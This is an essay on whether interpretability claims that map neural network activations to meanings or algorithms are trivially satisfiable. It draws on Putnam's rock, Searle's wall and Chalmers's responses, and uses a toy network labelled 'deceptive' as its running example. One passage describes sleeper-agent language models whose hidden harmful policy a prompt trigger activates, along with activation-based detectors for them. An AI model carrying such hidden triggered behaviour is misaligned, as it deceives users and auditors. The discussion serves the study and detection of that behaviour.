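# Whether mappings from neural network activations to meanings are trivially satisfiable

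## What a mapping from activations to meanings claims

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers mostly report either that a certain pattern of numbers has a particular meaning, such as "the text is in French", or that the network runs a certain algorithm. Both kinds of finding depend on a mapping, which is a rule that assigns meanings, or the states of a computation, to states of the network.

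Philosophers of computation have debated such rules since the late 1980s, when Hilary Putnam argued that if any rule will do, a rock or a wall runs every program. John Searle took up the argument in 1992. A kind of claim is trivially satisfiable when a suitable mapping exists for every system, or nearly every system, so we learn nothing about a particular system by making the claim about it. Whether interpretability claims are trivially satisfiable depends a good deal on the claim.

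### Activations, layers and features

A neural network is a chain of functions. In the notation of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the first layer holds a list of numbers h₁, the second holds h₂ = f₁(h₁), the third holds h₃ = f₂(h₂), and so on up to the output. Each number belongs to a unit and is called that unit's activation on the given input. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

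A network with two hidden units is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose a file holds the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and somebody has drafted a reply. An untrained network with arbitrary weights receives the filed answer, a, and the draft, b, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first hidden unit computes 0.5 + 0.4a − 0.3b, and the second computes 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.6b. The network prints "yes" if the second unit exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise.

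| Answer on file | Draft | Hidden activations | Meaning assigned afterwards | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | (0.5, 0.2) | honest | no |
| no | yes | (0.2, 0.8) | deceptive | yes |
| yes | no | (0.9, 0.3) | deceptive | no |
| yes | yes | (0.6, 0.9) | honest | yes |

The fourth column is the mapping. Someone ran the network on all four inputs, looked at which vector each produced, and wrote "deceptive" beside the vector whenever the draft and file disagreed. The column is therefore correct for all four inputs.

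A feature is a property that researchers say a network encodes, usually as a direction in activation space, with the property more strongly present the further a vector extends in that direction. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. In the table, (0.2, 0.8) is a vehicle and "deceptive" is a content, and the difficulty is to say what justifies putting the two in the same row.

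Researchers can also perform an intervention, which sets some activations to chosen values partway through the computation and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In an interchange intervention, the new values come from a run on another input. For example, when file and draft are both "no", the activations are (0.5, 0.2). Replacing the second activation with 0.8, its value when only the draft is "yes", produces (0.5, 0.8), a vector that has no row in the table, and the printed answer flips to "yes".

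### Running an algorithm

So far the mapping only attaches words to vectors. Saying that a system runs an algorithm also makes a claim about how its states follow one another. The plainest attempt to spell out that claim is the simple mapping account, which Peter Godfrey-Smith named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the account to papers Putnam wrote in the 1960s.

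A physical system P runs a computation M if and only if there is a function f from physical states of P to states of M that preserves M's transitions. This means that for every transition in M from m1 to m2, whenever P is in a state that f maps to m1, P then goes into a state that f maps to m2.

A physical system usually has far more states than a program does, so in practice f maps many physical states to a single computational state. The account requires only that the physical sequence match the computational one step by step under f.

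Now consider a short program for lying that stores the answer on file. It sets a variable D to "honest" if the draft agrees with the file and to "deceptive" if it disagrees. Then it prints the stored answer when D is "honest" and the opposite when D is "deceptive". Let f map (0.5, 0.2) to the state "no on file, honest", (0.2, 0.8) to "no on file, deceptive", (0.9, 0.3) to "yes on file, deceptive" and (0.6, 0.9) to "yes on file, honest". The condition holds in every row. For example, the program moves from "no on file, deceptive" to printing "yes", and the network moves from (0.2, 0.8) to printing "yes".

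Under the simple mapping account, then, this small, untrained computation runs a program for lying. This follows because the account lets anyone choose f after seeing the results, and because its condition applies only to the states that actually occurred.

### Where the mappings in interpretability come from

Interpretability researchers don't write such tables by hand. They have three main ways of arriving at a mapping, and each supports a different claim.

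The oldest kind of mapping is the probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a network's activations. The researcher chooses the property in advance. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. With two units, this amounts to separating the examples with a straight line. If the probe does well on new examples, the researcher can claim that information about the property is recoverable from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, warn that good accuracy does not show that the network uses that information.

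The fourth column of the table is an extreme kind of probe, with one entry for each example. A linear probe could not reproduce it, because the four points form a parallelogram with the two "honest" vectors at opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. Requiring the probe to be linear is still a weak safeguard here, since a straight line can reproduce fourteen of the sixteen possible yes/no columns for four rows.

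Researchers can also start from the network and label what they find. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, without being told what to look for, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs on which a given direction is most active and writes a label for it. The label is a claim about what some part of the network represents in general. In the toy network, the first unit peaks at 0.9 when the file has "yes" and the draft is "no", and a labeller who looked only at that case might well write "concealment". But the unit is also at 0.6 when both are "yes" and nothing is concealed, and it computes only a weighted difference plus a constant. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. Most labels don't establish this much,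 since looking at examples can only provide evidence of prediction.

The most ambitious kind of mapping aligns an algorithm with the network. The researcher writes an algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to part of a layer, and tests whether interventions on the two have the same effects (a relation called causal abstraction). The parts needn't be single units. The researcher first uses an invertible function, called an alignment map, to re-express the layer's activations in new coordinates, then matches the variables to some of those coordinates. The lying program has two variables to match, the answer on file and D. A researcher who proposes an alignment claims that the network produces its output by the algorithm's steps, which is a much stronger claim than one made with a probe or a label.

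### Three complaints

Skeptics of these mappings often say that one can read anything into a neural network. This objection conflates three complaints, which have different consequences for someone who relies on interpretability, such as an auditor deciding whether a model is deceiving its users.

**A mapping exists for every system.** If we replaced the toy network's weights with random ones, we could still write a new fourth column that is right every time, as long as the four inputs still gave four different vectors. The perfect score shows only that the hidden layer keeps the four inputs apart. *Computation in Context*, by the philosopher Curtis-Trudel, makes the same observation about physical systems in general. The argument that every system runs every computation needs only facts about how many states a system has, so we could decide whether an object computes without any empirical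 investigation. The simple mapping account also undermines explanations. We might say that a laptop is slow to sort a list because it runs selection sort, a slow algorithm. That explanation works only if the laptop does not also run the faster mergesort, and on this account it runs both.

The complaint applies to neural networks as well as to rocks and laptops. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network aligns with any algorithm if the alignment map can take any form.

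This is the worst of the three for the auditor. If she would be just as certain to find a deceptive program in an honest model, finding one in the suspect model gives her no evidence of deception. Nor should she be reassured if she finds none, because such a program always exists under the unrestricted standard and she would have found it by searching longer.

**Many incompatible mappings fit one system.** Another program, which ignores the file and prints the draft, also fits the toy network, matching every row as the lying program does. In the lying program, the printed answer depends on a variable for deception, which the other program doesn't have.

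If every program fits every system, then every system has rival descriptions, but a system can have rival descriptions without every program fitting it. For example, exactly two algorithms might fit a certain trained network, while hardly any other network fits either of them. Discovering this would be a real finding, but the auditor still wouldn't know which of the two the network uses. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the observations do not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats it as the field's deeper statistical problem, partly because explanations that agree on the observed data can diverge arbitrarily on new inputs. If an accusation and an innocent explanation have passed the same tests and the auditor builds a monitor on the wrong one, she may not find out until the model receives an input that nobody tried.

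**A mapping can fit but explain nothing.** Even a rare mapping with no rivals may not help explain what a network does. The toy network's hidden layer carries information about whether the draft and the file agree, since someone with the table can read it off. But if we hold the draft fixed and change the file, the printed answer never changes. So the label "deceptive" may describe something about the hidden layer, but it doesn't help explain what the network prints.

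The table doesn't help with new cases either. Suppose the file is illegible, coded as 0.5, and the draft is "no". The hidden vector is then (0.7, 0.25), which has no row in the table, but "print the draft" still gives the right prediction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) draw a similar distinction. They accept a very liberal standard for when a network implements an algorithm, but deny that every true claim of this kind explains much, because we usually want an explanation to tell us something about behaviour we haven't yet observed.

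The word "deception" may also claim too much. A draft that disagrees with the file could be an honest mistake, and Williams and colleagues list as open questions what deception would be in a language model and whether current models have the states of mind it requires. *The Dead Salmons* describes the general problem as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

Whether it matters that a mapping is idle depends on what the auditor wants it for. A mapping can serve as an alarm without explaining anything. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt activates. The experimenters took pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the average difference in activations as a detector.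 It distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered input would almost always score higher than an untriggered one. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of input are so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the score is poor evidence that this particular direction stands for danger, although the detector still works as an alarm.

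Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the thousand sparse-autoencoder features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-looking labels may still contribute to deception. The team's conclusion depends on what the features do, which a label that merely fits its examples does not establish.

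The complaints also need different remedies, which is the practical reason to keep them apart. Running the same method on a network with random weights shows whether the method would have found its mapping even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons* recommends this comparison but calls it a low bar. The comparison doesn't help choose between two descriptions that both fit the trained network. For that, the paper proposes accepting a narrower class of explanations or making more targeted interventions. A probe could also beat its random-weights comparison by a wide margin, with no rival description, and still detect information that the rest of the network never uses.

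## How a wall or a rock can be said to run any program

On the simple mapping account, the toy network of the last section runs a program for lying. That network accepted inputs and printed answers, but the philosophers who first raised the problem wrote about a bucket of water, a wall and a rock, which do neither.

### A pail of water and a wall

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised the oldest of these examples in a conference discussion in 1978. As the philosopher Shagrir summarises it, Hinckfuss argued that a bucket of water sitting in the sun implements the functional organization of a human being, under a suitable categorization of the water's states. A functional organization is the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever the system is made of.

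The pail is a problem for functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organization. If functionalism is true and the pail has the same functional organization as a person, then the pail has a mind.

William Lycan, who discussed the pail in print in 1981, took the example to mean that the water might by chance come to have a human's functional organization for a while. A functionalist can accept that, because it would be very rare and most pails of water would never have a mind. Only Shagrir's reading makes the claim that the water has this organization trivially satisfiable, because it lets us group the water's states in whatever way produces the match, without relying on chance.

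*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) gave the problem its best-known example. Searle started from Alan Turing's definition of computation, in which a machine rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer has no tape and no 0s or 1s inside it, only things that we can treat as 0s and 1s. We could treat almost anything this way. For example, the philosopher Ned Block had described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls a gate open.

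Searle argued that if a computer is whatever we can describe in 0s and 1s, then every object is a digital computer under some description, including the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas. He thought this should have worried his colleagues. He also argued that for any program, some sufficiently complex object is running it. For example, he said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall was isomorphic to WordStar's formal structure. In other words, the parts of the pattern match the parts of the program one for one, with the same relations between them. Searle said that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

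Searle did not say which molecules he had in mind or how to find them. His argument depends on the wall being big enough that some of what happens inside it must match the program. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, a report of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, retells the story with Microsoft Word in place of WordStar and uses Hilary Putnam's argument to explain why we should expect a match. Putnam had published that argument, which he presented as a proof, two years before Searle's address. It doesn't depend on size, so it applies to a pebble as much as to a wall.

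### Putnam's theorem

Putnam proves the theorem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, quotes it: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which includes nearly everything. A finite automaton, or finite-state automaton, is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. In the basic version of the theorem, the automaton has no inputs or outputs, so each state has one fixed successor.

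*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's proof in order to criticise it. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. Using six minutes for simplicity, the task is to show that a rock goes through the sequence ABABAB between 12:00 and 12:06.

Putnam begins with the premise that an ordinary physical system is never in the same maximal state twice. A maximal state specifies the system's physical makeup in perfect detail. He argues that electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock reaches every ordinary system, so something about a rock is always slightly different from before. Chalmers suspects there are exceptions, because signals from several sources might cancel out, but he accepts the premise for the sake of argument. A theorem that covered only systems that never repeat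 a state would still be a strong result.

Next, cut the six minutes into one-minute steps beginning at times t₁ (12:00) to t₆ (12:05), with t₇ as the end of the run. Write St(S, t) for the total state of the system S at time t. For each step, collect all the total states that the rock passes through:

sᵢ = all the states St(S, t) with tᵢ ≤ t < tᵢ₊₁

Putnam pictures each sᵢ as a region of phase space, where each point represents one possible total state. Each step includes its first instant but not its last, so the rock is in exactly one region at any moment. Since no total state recurs, the six regions don't overlap.

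The last step is to group the regions. Let the physical state a be the disjunction (or-statement) "s₁ or s₃ or s₅", and let b be "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The mapping f assigns A to a and B to b. During the six minutes, the rock goes from a to b, back to a, and so on, exactly as the automaton goes from A to B and back.

The same method works for other automata. The last column of this table matches the same rock, over the same six minutes, to a three-state traffic-light automaton.

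| Minute beginning | Region | Alternating automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | red |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | green |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | amber |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | red |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | green |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | amber |

The only fact the proof uses about the rock is that its total state never recurs. If the total state halfway through the first minute came back a minute later, it would belong to both s₁ and s₂, and f would have to assign it both A and B, so f would not be a function. As long as the regions are separate, the rock's composition, temperature and structure make no difference. We could write A or B beside the six minutes in 64 different ways, and the rock would fit every one equally well. The "deceptive" column for the toy network likewise required only that the four vectors be different.

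We can now construct the pattern that Searle only asserted. A real computer has a finite memory, so it is a finite-state automaton with an enormous number of states. Suppose it runs WordStar on keystrokes already stored in memory, so that it needs no input, and takes four million steps a second, or 240 million a minute. We can divide a minute of the wall's history into 240 million slices, name each slice after the computer's state at the corresponding step, and group the slices that share a name. Under this mapping, the wall goes through the same sequence of states as the computer, and in that sense it "runs" WordStar for a minute.

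Putnam also wanted to show that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b, because b merely following a would not seem enough. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in a at a certain moment and knows the boundary conditions, meaning what is acting on the rock from outside. From these the being can work out the rock's exact total state. If it also knows the later boundary conditions and the laws of nature, it can work out everything the rock will do for the rest of the interval, including its change to b. This is the weakest part of the proof, and Chalmers objects that the being should not be allowed to use the later boundary conditions.

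### One run, described afterwards

Putnam's theorem guarantees only that a rock can be matched to one actual run of a program, which is a narrower claim than that a rock runs every program. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D and a rule that C leads to D, but never reaches either state when it starts in A. The construction gives the rock nothing that corresponds to C or D. It reproduces only what Chalmers calls a trace, the sequence of states an automaton goes through on one occasion. Chalmers replies that running a program also requires getting the unused rules right.

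Putnam had considered a related objection, based on a well-known analysis of causation in which a causes b only if b would not have happened without a. The test is then whether the rock would still have gone into b if it had not been in a. Putnam replied that the answer depends on how similar various imaginary worlds are to ours, and that this notion of similarity is even vaguer than the notion of running a program, which it was meant to clarify. His reply has some force against that test, but much less against the demand that the rock go into b however it came to be in a, because that demand doesn't require ranking worlds by similarity.

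We also can't define the states until the run is over. To say which physical conditions make up s₁, we need to know which total states the rock went through between 12:00 and 12:01. At 12:06 the rock enters a new total state that belongs to neither a nor b. We could call the next minute s₇ and add it to a to continue the match, but we would choose a only because A comes next under the automaton's rule. Someone matching the rock to the traffic light would call the same minute red. So we can't use the mapping to predict what the rock will do next.

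The states themselves do not change with time, though critics have sometimes said they do, and Chalmers defends Putnam on this point. State a is a fixed collection of physical conditions. We used the clock times only to specify that collection, so if the rock somehow returned to one of those conditions next year, it would be in state a again. Critics can still ask whether such a mixed collection should count as a state at all.

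### Inputs and outputs

Putnam's theorem covers programs without inputs or outputs, which are of limited use, and he accepted that it could not cover other programs in the same way. A rock can't run a chess program if there is no way to input the opponent's move. We also can't count just anything as an input or output, as we did with internal states, because our purposes usually restrict what can play those roles.

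He therefore argued for the more limited conclusion that a system realizes every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as it does. As before, the system passes through a series of internal states that never recur, this time while receiving inputs. We label each state with the one the automaton would be in at that point, given its earlier state and the inputs so far. The system already produces the right outputs, so its inputs, labeled states and outputs all match the automaton's.

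Chalmers compares two automata. One outputs zero whatever it receives. The other takes a number, checks exhaustively whether it is prime, and outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the answer. Nobody could tell them apart from outside. If a simple device that can only print zeros receives the number 7, its internal state keeps changing, for the same reason a rock's does. We can label one state "7 divided by 2 leaves 1", the next "7 divided by 3 leaves 1", and so on up to 6, then label the following state "prime". By Putnam's standard, the device has tested whether 7 is prime. Chalmers's main objection is that the labels would also have to be correct for inputs the device never received.

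This version matters more for interpretability than the rock does. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, which a researcher can't reinterpret at will, so only the internal activations are open to interpretation, like the internal states in Putnam's argument. If the argument worked, saying which algorithm a model uses would add nothing to a description of its behaviour. An auditor who looked inside a model because its behaviour alone couldn't show whether it was deceiving her would get only a redescription of that behaviour.

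Putnam concluded that if having a functional organization amounts to behaving as if one had it, then functionalism reduces to behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had offered their view as an improvement on behaviourism because they thought it mattered how a system produces its behaviour.

Many people who hope to build artificial minds assume that running the right program is enough to have a mind. Combined with the basic theorem, this assumption implies that a rock has a mind. Chalmers describes the choice as one between accepting an extreme form of panpsychism, the view that minds are everywhere, and giving up the assumption. Putnam gave it up and concluded that computational functionalism, which explains having a mind as running the right program, can't be the foundation of a theory of mind. This was a notable change,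 since his own papers of the 1960s are the source of the simple mapping account.

We can block both conclusions without disputing the claim about non-repeating states. The controversial premise is Putnam's assumption about what it takes to run a program, which is that any collection of physical states may stand for a computational state and the match only has to hold over what actually happened. The arguments about Hinckfuss's pail and Searle's wall rely on the same freedom to group states. Anyone who rejects this premise needs a better account of running a program, and the simple mapping account is hard to replace. Curtis-Trudel points out that it relies only on structure-preserving maps, which we already understand well, and that it fits a wide range of computational models.

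### Searle's second argument

Searle did not think his case depended on the wall. In the same address he said that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result, and that programmers and engineers were right to treat it as a quirk of Turing's definition. He mentioned unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, which suggested that a realistic definition would stress features such as causal relations among a program's states and the ability to program and control the machine.

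But Searle thought that a tighter definition would leave a deeper problem, which is that syntax, the arrangement of symbols apart from what they stand for, is not a physical property like mass. We define carburettors by their physical effects, which limits what they can be made of, but we define computers by their 0s and 1s, and something is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. Block's electrical gates, for example, use 4 volts and 7 volts, and Block agrees that only convention makes one of these a 1.

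Refuting the wall example would not undermine this argument, because the example concerns how many systems fit a program and the argument concerns what kind of fact it is that any system fits one. Even if no wall has ever run WordStar, Searle could still say that the computer on his desk runs a word processor only relative to the people who built it and use it.

Searle thought that we might well discover events in his brain whose pattern matched vi, the text editor he was using, but he argued that the pattern would be a computation only if somebody also interpreted it as one. He compared this with chairs. We might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as one until someone sits on it or at least regards it as a seat. He was not saying that we can find whatever patterns we like in nature.

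Searle concluded that nobody could discover that the brain is intrinsically a digital computer. He said that the claim "does not get up to the level of falsehood", because it has no clear sense. With an ordinary computer, the user does the interpreting. With the brain, a theorist has to imagine a little interpreter inside the head, called a homunculus, and so assumes the kind of mind the theory was meant to explain. Searle kept this view in his 1992 book. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Graham White, he says that without a homunculus there is "no computation, just an electronic circuit".

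Searle makes an exception for a person who works through a long division by consciously following rules. He accepts that the program is then part of what produces the answer, but denies that anything similar happens in the unconscious workings of the brain.

This argument is separate from Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which a person follows a program for answering in Chinese without understanding a word. There Searle assumed that a computer has syntax and argued that syntax isn't enough for meaning, but a decade later he withdrew the assumption.

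The argument depends on the premise that computation consists in assigned symbols. An opponent can reject this premise and say that the 0s and 1s are shorthand for distinct physical states and the transitions between them, which exist whether or not anyone observes them. Searle answers that a physical state counts as computational only relative to a role or interpretation we assign to it, which comes close to repeating his conclusion. Chalmers grants that an observer may choose among several computational descriptions of a system, but holds that each description is true or false whatever the observer thinks.

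Searle's view has the odd consequence that a hidden unit in a trained network would have no meaning until an interpretability researcher gave it one. Users treat the network's input and output text as language, but the hidden activations have no users. Although engineers choose the training procedure, nobody decides in advance what a given hidden unit stands for.

Yet the researcher may not lose much, because Searle allows that she can discover a pattern and that someone who knows it can predict the later stages of a process from the earlier ones. If she claimed only that the activations follow a certain pattern, without calling it computation, his second argument would not count against her. She would still have to show that she had found the pattern in the network rather than constructing it afterwards, as Putnam did with the rock.

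## Requiring the mapping to hold for other inputs and for separate parts

The labels on Putnam's rock had to be correct only for the six minutes we watched. An obvious way to exclude the rock is to require that the mapping also hold for runs that did not happen. If that isn't enough, we can require it to account for inputs and outputs, and then for the separate parts of the system. Chalmers worked through these requirements in 1996. He repeatedly found that Putnam's argument failed a requirement and then revised the argument to meet it, which shows that some of the requirements are easy to satisfy.

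### Runs that did not happen

On a literal reading of the simple mapping account, a system breaks a transition rule only if it enters the first state and then doesn't enter the second. Putnam's rock never enters a state labelled C, so it satisfies the rule "C leads to D".

Chalmers replaces this with what he calls a strong conditional. For every transition in the program from a state P to a state Q, any physical state that f maps to P must reliably cause the system to enter one that f maps to Q, however the system got there. Every program state must also have at least one physical state that f maps to it. He compares the requirement to a law of nature. If two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some unusual circumstance, we wouldn't call that the law of gravity.

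The rock fails this test even for the transitions it actually made. Putnam needed the rock to be open to outside influences so that its total state would never recur, but that openness makes its transitions unreliable. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, asks what would have happened if one extra photon had hit the rock at the start, or if the rock had been a trillionth of a degree warmer. It would have passed through slightly different total states, and Putnam's construction doesn't specify whether those count as A, B or neither.

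Many philosophers thought this solved the problem. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, argued that requiring reliable transitions between states was enough to rule out Searle's wall. But by 1996 he had found a way around this requirement.

It takes two simple components, a clock and a dial. A clock, in his sense, is any part of a system that reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can take many positions and stays in whichever one we set. A rock with a wristwatch attached has a clock, and a mark on the rock that could have been somewhere else can serve as a dial.

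Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, but also has rules taking C to D and D to A. On the actual run it starts in A, so it never reaches C or D. We label the combinations of clock state and dial position as follows.

| Clock state | Dial at 1 (actual run) | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |

The actual run follows the middle column. If somebody had set the dial to 2, the system would have started in C, then moved to D and then A, as the rules require. An automaton with more unvisited states may need more dial positions. The only difficulty is in the last row, because we haven't said what follows clock state 4. Chalmers solves this by assuming a clock that never runs out of new states, and he thinks most continuous systems probably contain one.

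Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs, even under the stronger requirement. Sprevak points out that almost every system we care about has a clock and a dial.

Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so its diagram is just a line that runs into a loop, or a few such lines. He thinks nothing so simple could describe a mind. Like these automata, a videotape of someone's life goes through a fixed sequence, and it could not have responded differently if the world had been different.

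Some philosophers doubt that unused rules should matter, at least for consciousness. Chalmers describes a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Suppose part of a system is idle during a run, and we block a connection there that would have mattered only if something else had happened. The system no longer satisfies one of the strong conditionals, so it no longer implements the program. Yet Maudlin finds it implausible that this could change or remove the system's conscious experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, also sets the unused rules aside. He defends only a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that every open system implements the trace of a single run over a finite time.

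An auditor doesn't need to settle that dispute. She wants to know what a model would do with prompts that nobody has tried, and she can't learn that from a trace.

### Inputs and outputs

Once an automaton has inputs, a state can have several successors. The mapping is then right only if, for every pair of a state and an input, the system goes into the right next state and produces the right output. A clock fails this test because it moves to the same next state whatever the input. We can't always fix this by relabeling the states, because the same physical state may follow two pairs for which the automaton requires different successors.

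Sprevak observes that the requirement adds almost nothing if any physical event may stand for any input. We could treat a thin layer around the rock as its own physical system and label its changing states as inputs and outputs, just as Putnam labelled the interior. The requirement is a real constraint only if inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical kind, such as keystrokes and written text for a word processor.

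Even then, Chalmers can repair the construction by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. This could be a written list of the inputs so far.

For example, suppose a device accepts 0s and 1s, adds each digit to a list, and always prints 0. An automaton also always prints 0, but it tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. We label the list "1, 0, 1" as "even", the list "1, 0, 0" as "odd", and so on for every possible list. Whichever digit comes next, the label of the device's new list matches the automaton's next state. This is true even of lists that nobody has ever entered, so the device satisfies all the strong conditionals. But the device never counts the 1s, because we did that ourselves when we wrote the labels.

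The same method shows that every system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. The dial covers any states that the inputs can't reach. So the device that could only print zeros does test for primes once we give it a list and a dial, and it does so for every number, including those it never receives. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it.

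Chalmers draws a similar lesson about people. If having a mind depended only on which finite-state automaton someone implements, then any two people with the same behavioral dispositions would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. The result may also cover Ned Block's giant lookup table, which stores an output for every possible series of inputs. A finite table eventually runs out of entries, so whether it qualifies depends on whether we excuse its failures after that point. Chalmers asks whether the same problem applies to human beings, since their lifetimes are also finite.

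He also gives an argument that doesn't need a list or a dial. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton with that behaviour. If a system's mental properties come from the simplest automaton sufficient for its behaviour, and any further detail is irrelevant, then two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. A functionalist has to either deny that the further detail is irrelevant or give up the idea that finite-state automata are the basis of the mind.

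Language models come close to having an input memory, because a model that can look back over its whole prompt may well have different activations for every prompt. If so, someone with unlimited freedom to group those activations could map them onto any finite-state automaton that produces the same text, at least for prompts that fit in the model's context window.

We might exclude the list, which does nothing to produce the output, by requiring every part we label to be causally relevant. Chalmers doubts that this would work, because some automata carry out complicated calculations but print zero whatever the result. The requirement would exclude those calculations too.

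Others defend the counterfactual requirement by counting how many automata it excludes. Suppose an automaton has ten states and ten possible inputs. Each of its 100 pairs of state and input has ten possible successors, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible transition tables. If a physical system has 50 states and receives the same ten inputs, we can sort its states into ten groups in at most 10⁵⁰ ways, and each grouping fits at most one table. With its causal structure fixed, the system can therefore implement at most one in 10⁵⁰ of the possible tables.

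This is a real restriction, but the figure depends on how many states the physical system has. With 100 states there would be as many possible groupings as tables, and the limit would disappear. An input memory has a new state for every input sequence, so it easily avoids the limit. Even for the system with 50 states, the count allows a vast number of automata, which will not satisfy someone who thinks a system should implement only one or a few.

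Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, would stop adding requirements. He keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water runs whatever program the brain runs. The bucket has a mind only if running the right program is sufficient for having one, and he rejects that assumption. He thinks a science of mind should start with abilities such as using language and planning, and a bucket has no such abilities to explain. This argument applies to the bucket but not to a language model, which does have such abilities. Schweizer also wants a computational theory to specify the steps between input and output, but if the mapping is unrestricted, every set of steps that gives the right outputs will fit.

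### Separate parts

The device with the list passes because "even" is a single label that covers indefinitely many lists. Most programs instead have several variables, and one can change while the others stay the same.

Chalmers therefore introduces the combinatorial state automaton. Its state is a vector [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ] whose components each take one of a finite number of values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the whole current vector and any input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, with the region's states standing for the component's values. The system must also reliably go from every combination of values and inputs to the combination of values that the rules require.

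An automaton has three components, X, Y and Z, each either 0 or 1. The next value of X is 1 if Y and Z differ and 0 if they are the same. The next value of Y is the current value of X, and the next value of Z is the current value of Y. If the automaton starts in 100 (X is 1, Y and Z are 0), it goes through seven combinations and then repeats. The remaining combination, 000, does not change. The table matches the seven combinations to the positions of the hand on a seven-hour clock.

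| Position of hand | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the components didn't need separate regions, this one clock would be enough, with a dial to cover 000. We would define "X is 1" as the hand being at 1, 3, 4 or 5, and define the other values in the same way. The mapping would still hold if we moved the hand ourselves. Moving it from 1 to 4 changes only Y, and the hand then goes on to 5, which is correct. Chalmers shows that, without some requirement of independence, any system that implements the version with one label per combination also implements the version with components. But the clock has only one moving part, so X, Y and Z all describe the position of the same hand.

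The separate regions must also respond to each other in the way the rules require. Suppose we put three of these clocks side by side and read X from one, Y from another and Z from the third. If they start at the same position, they always give the right values. Now set all three to position 1, which gives 100, and turn only the Y clock to position 2. The state is 110, so the next state should be 111. Instead, the X and Z clocks move to position 2 and the Y clock moves to position 3, which gives 000. All three values are wrong because nothing connects the clocks.

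An accidental match is therefore unlikely. The three-component automaton has eight combinations, each with eight possible successors, so there are 8⁸ possible tables, or about 17 million. If we picked the successors at random, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in 17 million. Chalmers makes the same calculation for 1,000 components with ten values each. This gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, each with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors, so he puts the chance below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

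We shouldn't treat this as a literal probability, because real physical systems don't move between states at random. The calculation also assumes that we have already decided which physical states count as which values. Someone determined to find a match could try many groupings, but this problem is less serious than it looks. If three parts have ten physical states each, we can sort those states into 0s and 1s in about a billion ways. However, the rules must then hold for a thousand combinations of physical states, with roughly one chance in eight each time. Chalmers concedes that we can't prove ordinary objects fail the test while we don't know the ultimate constituents of matter, since every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure.

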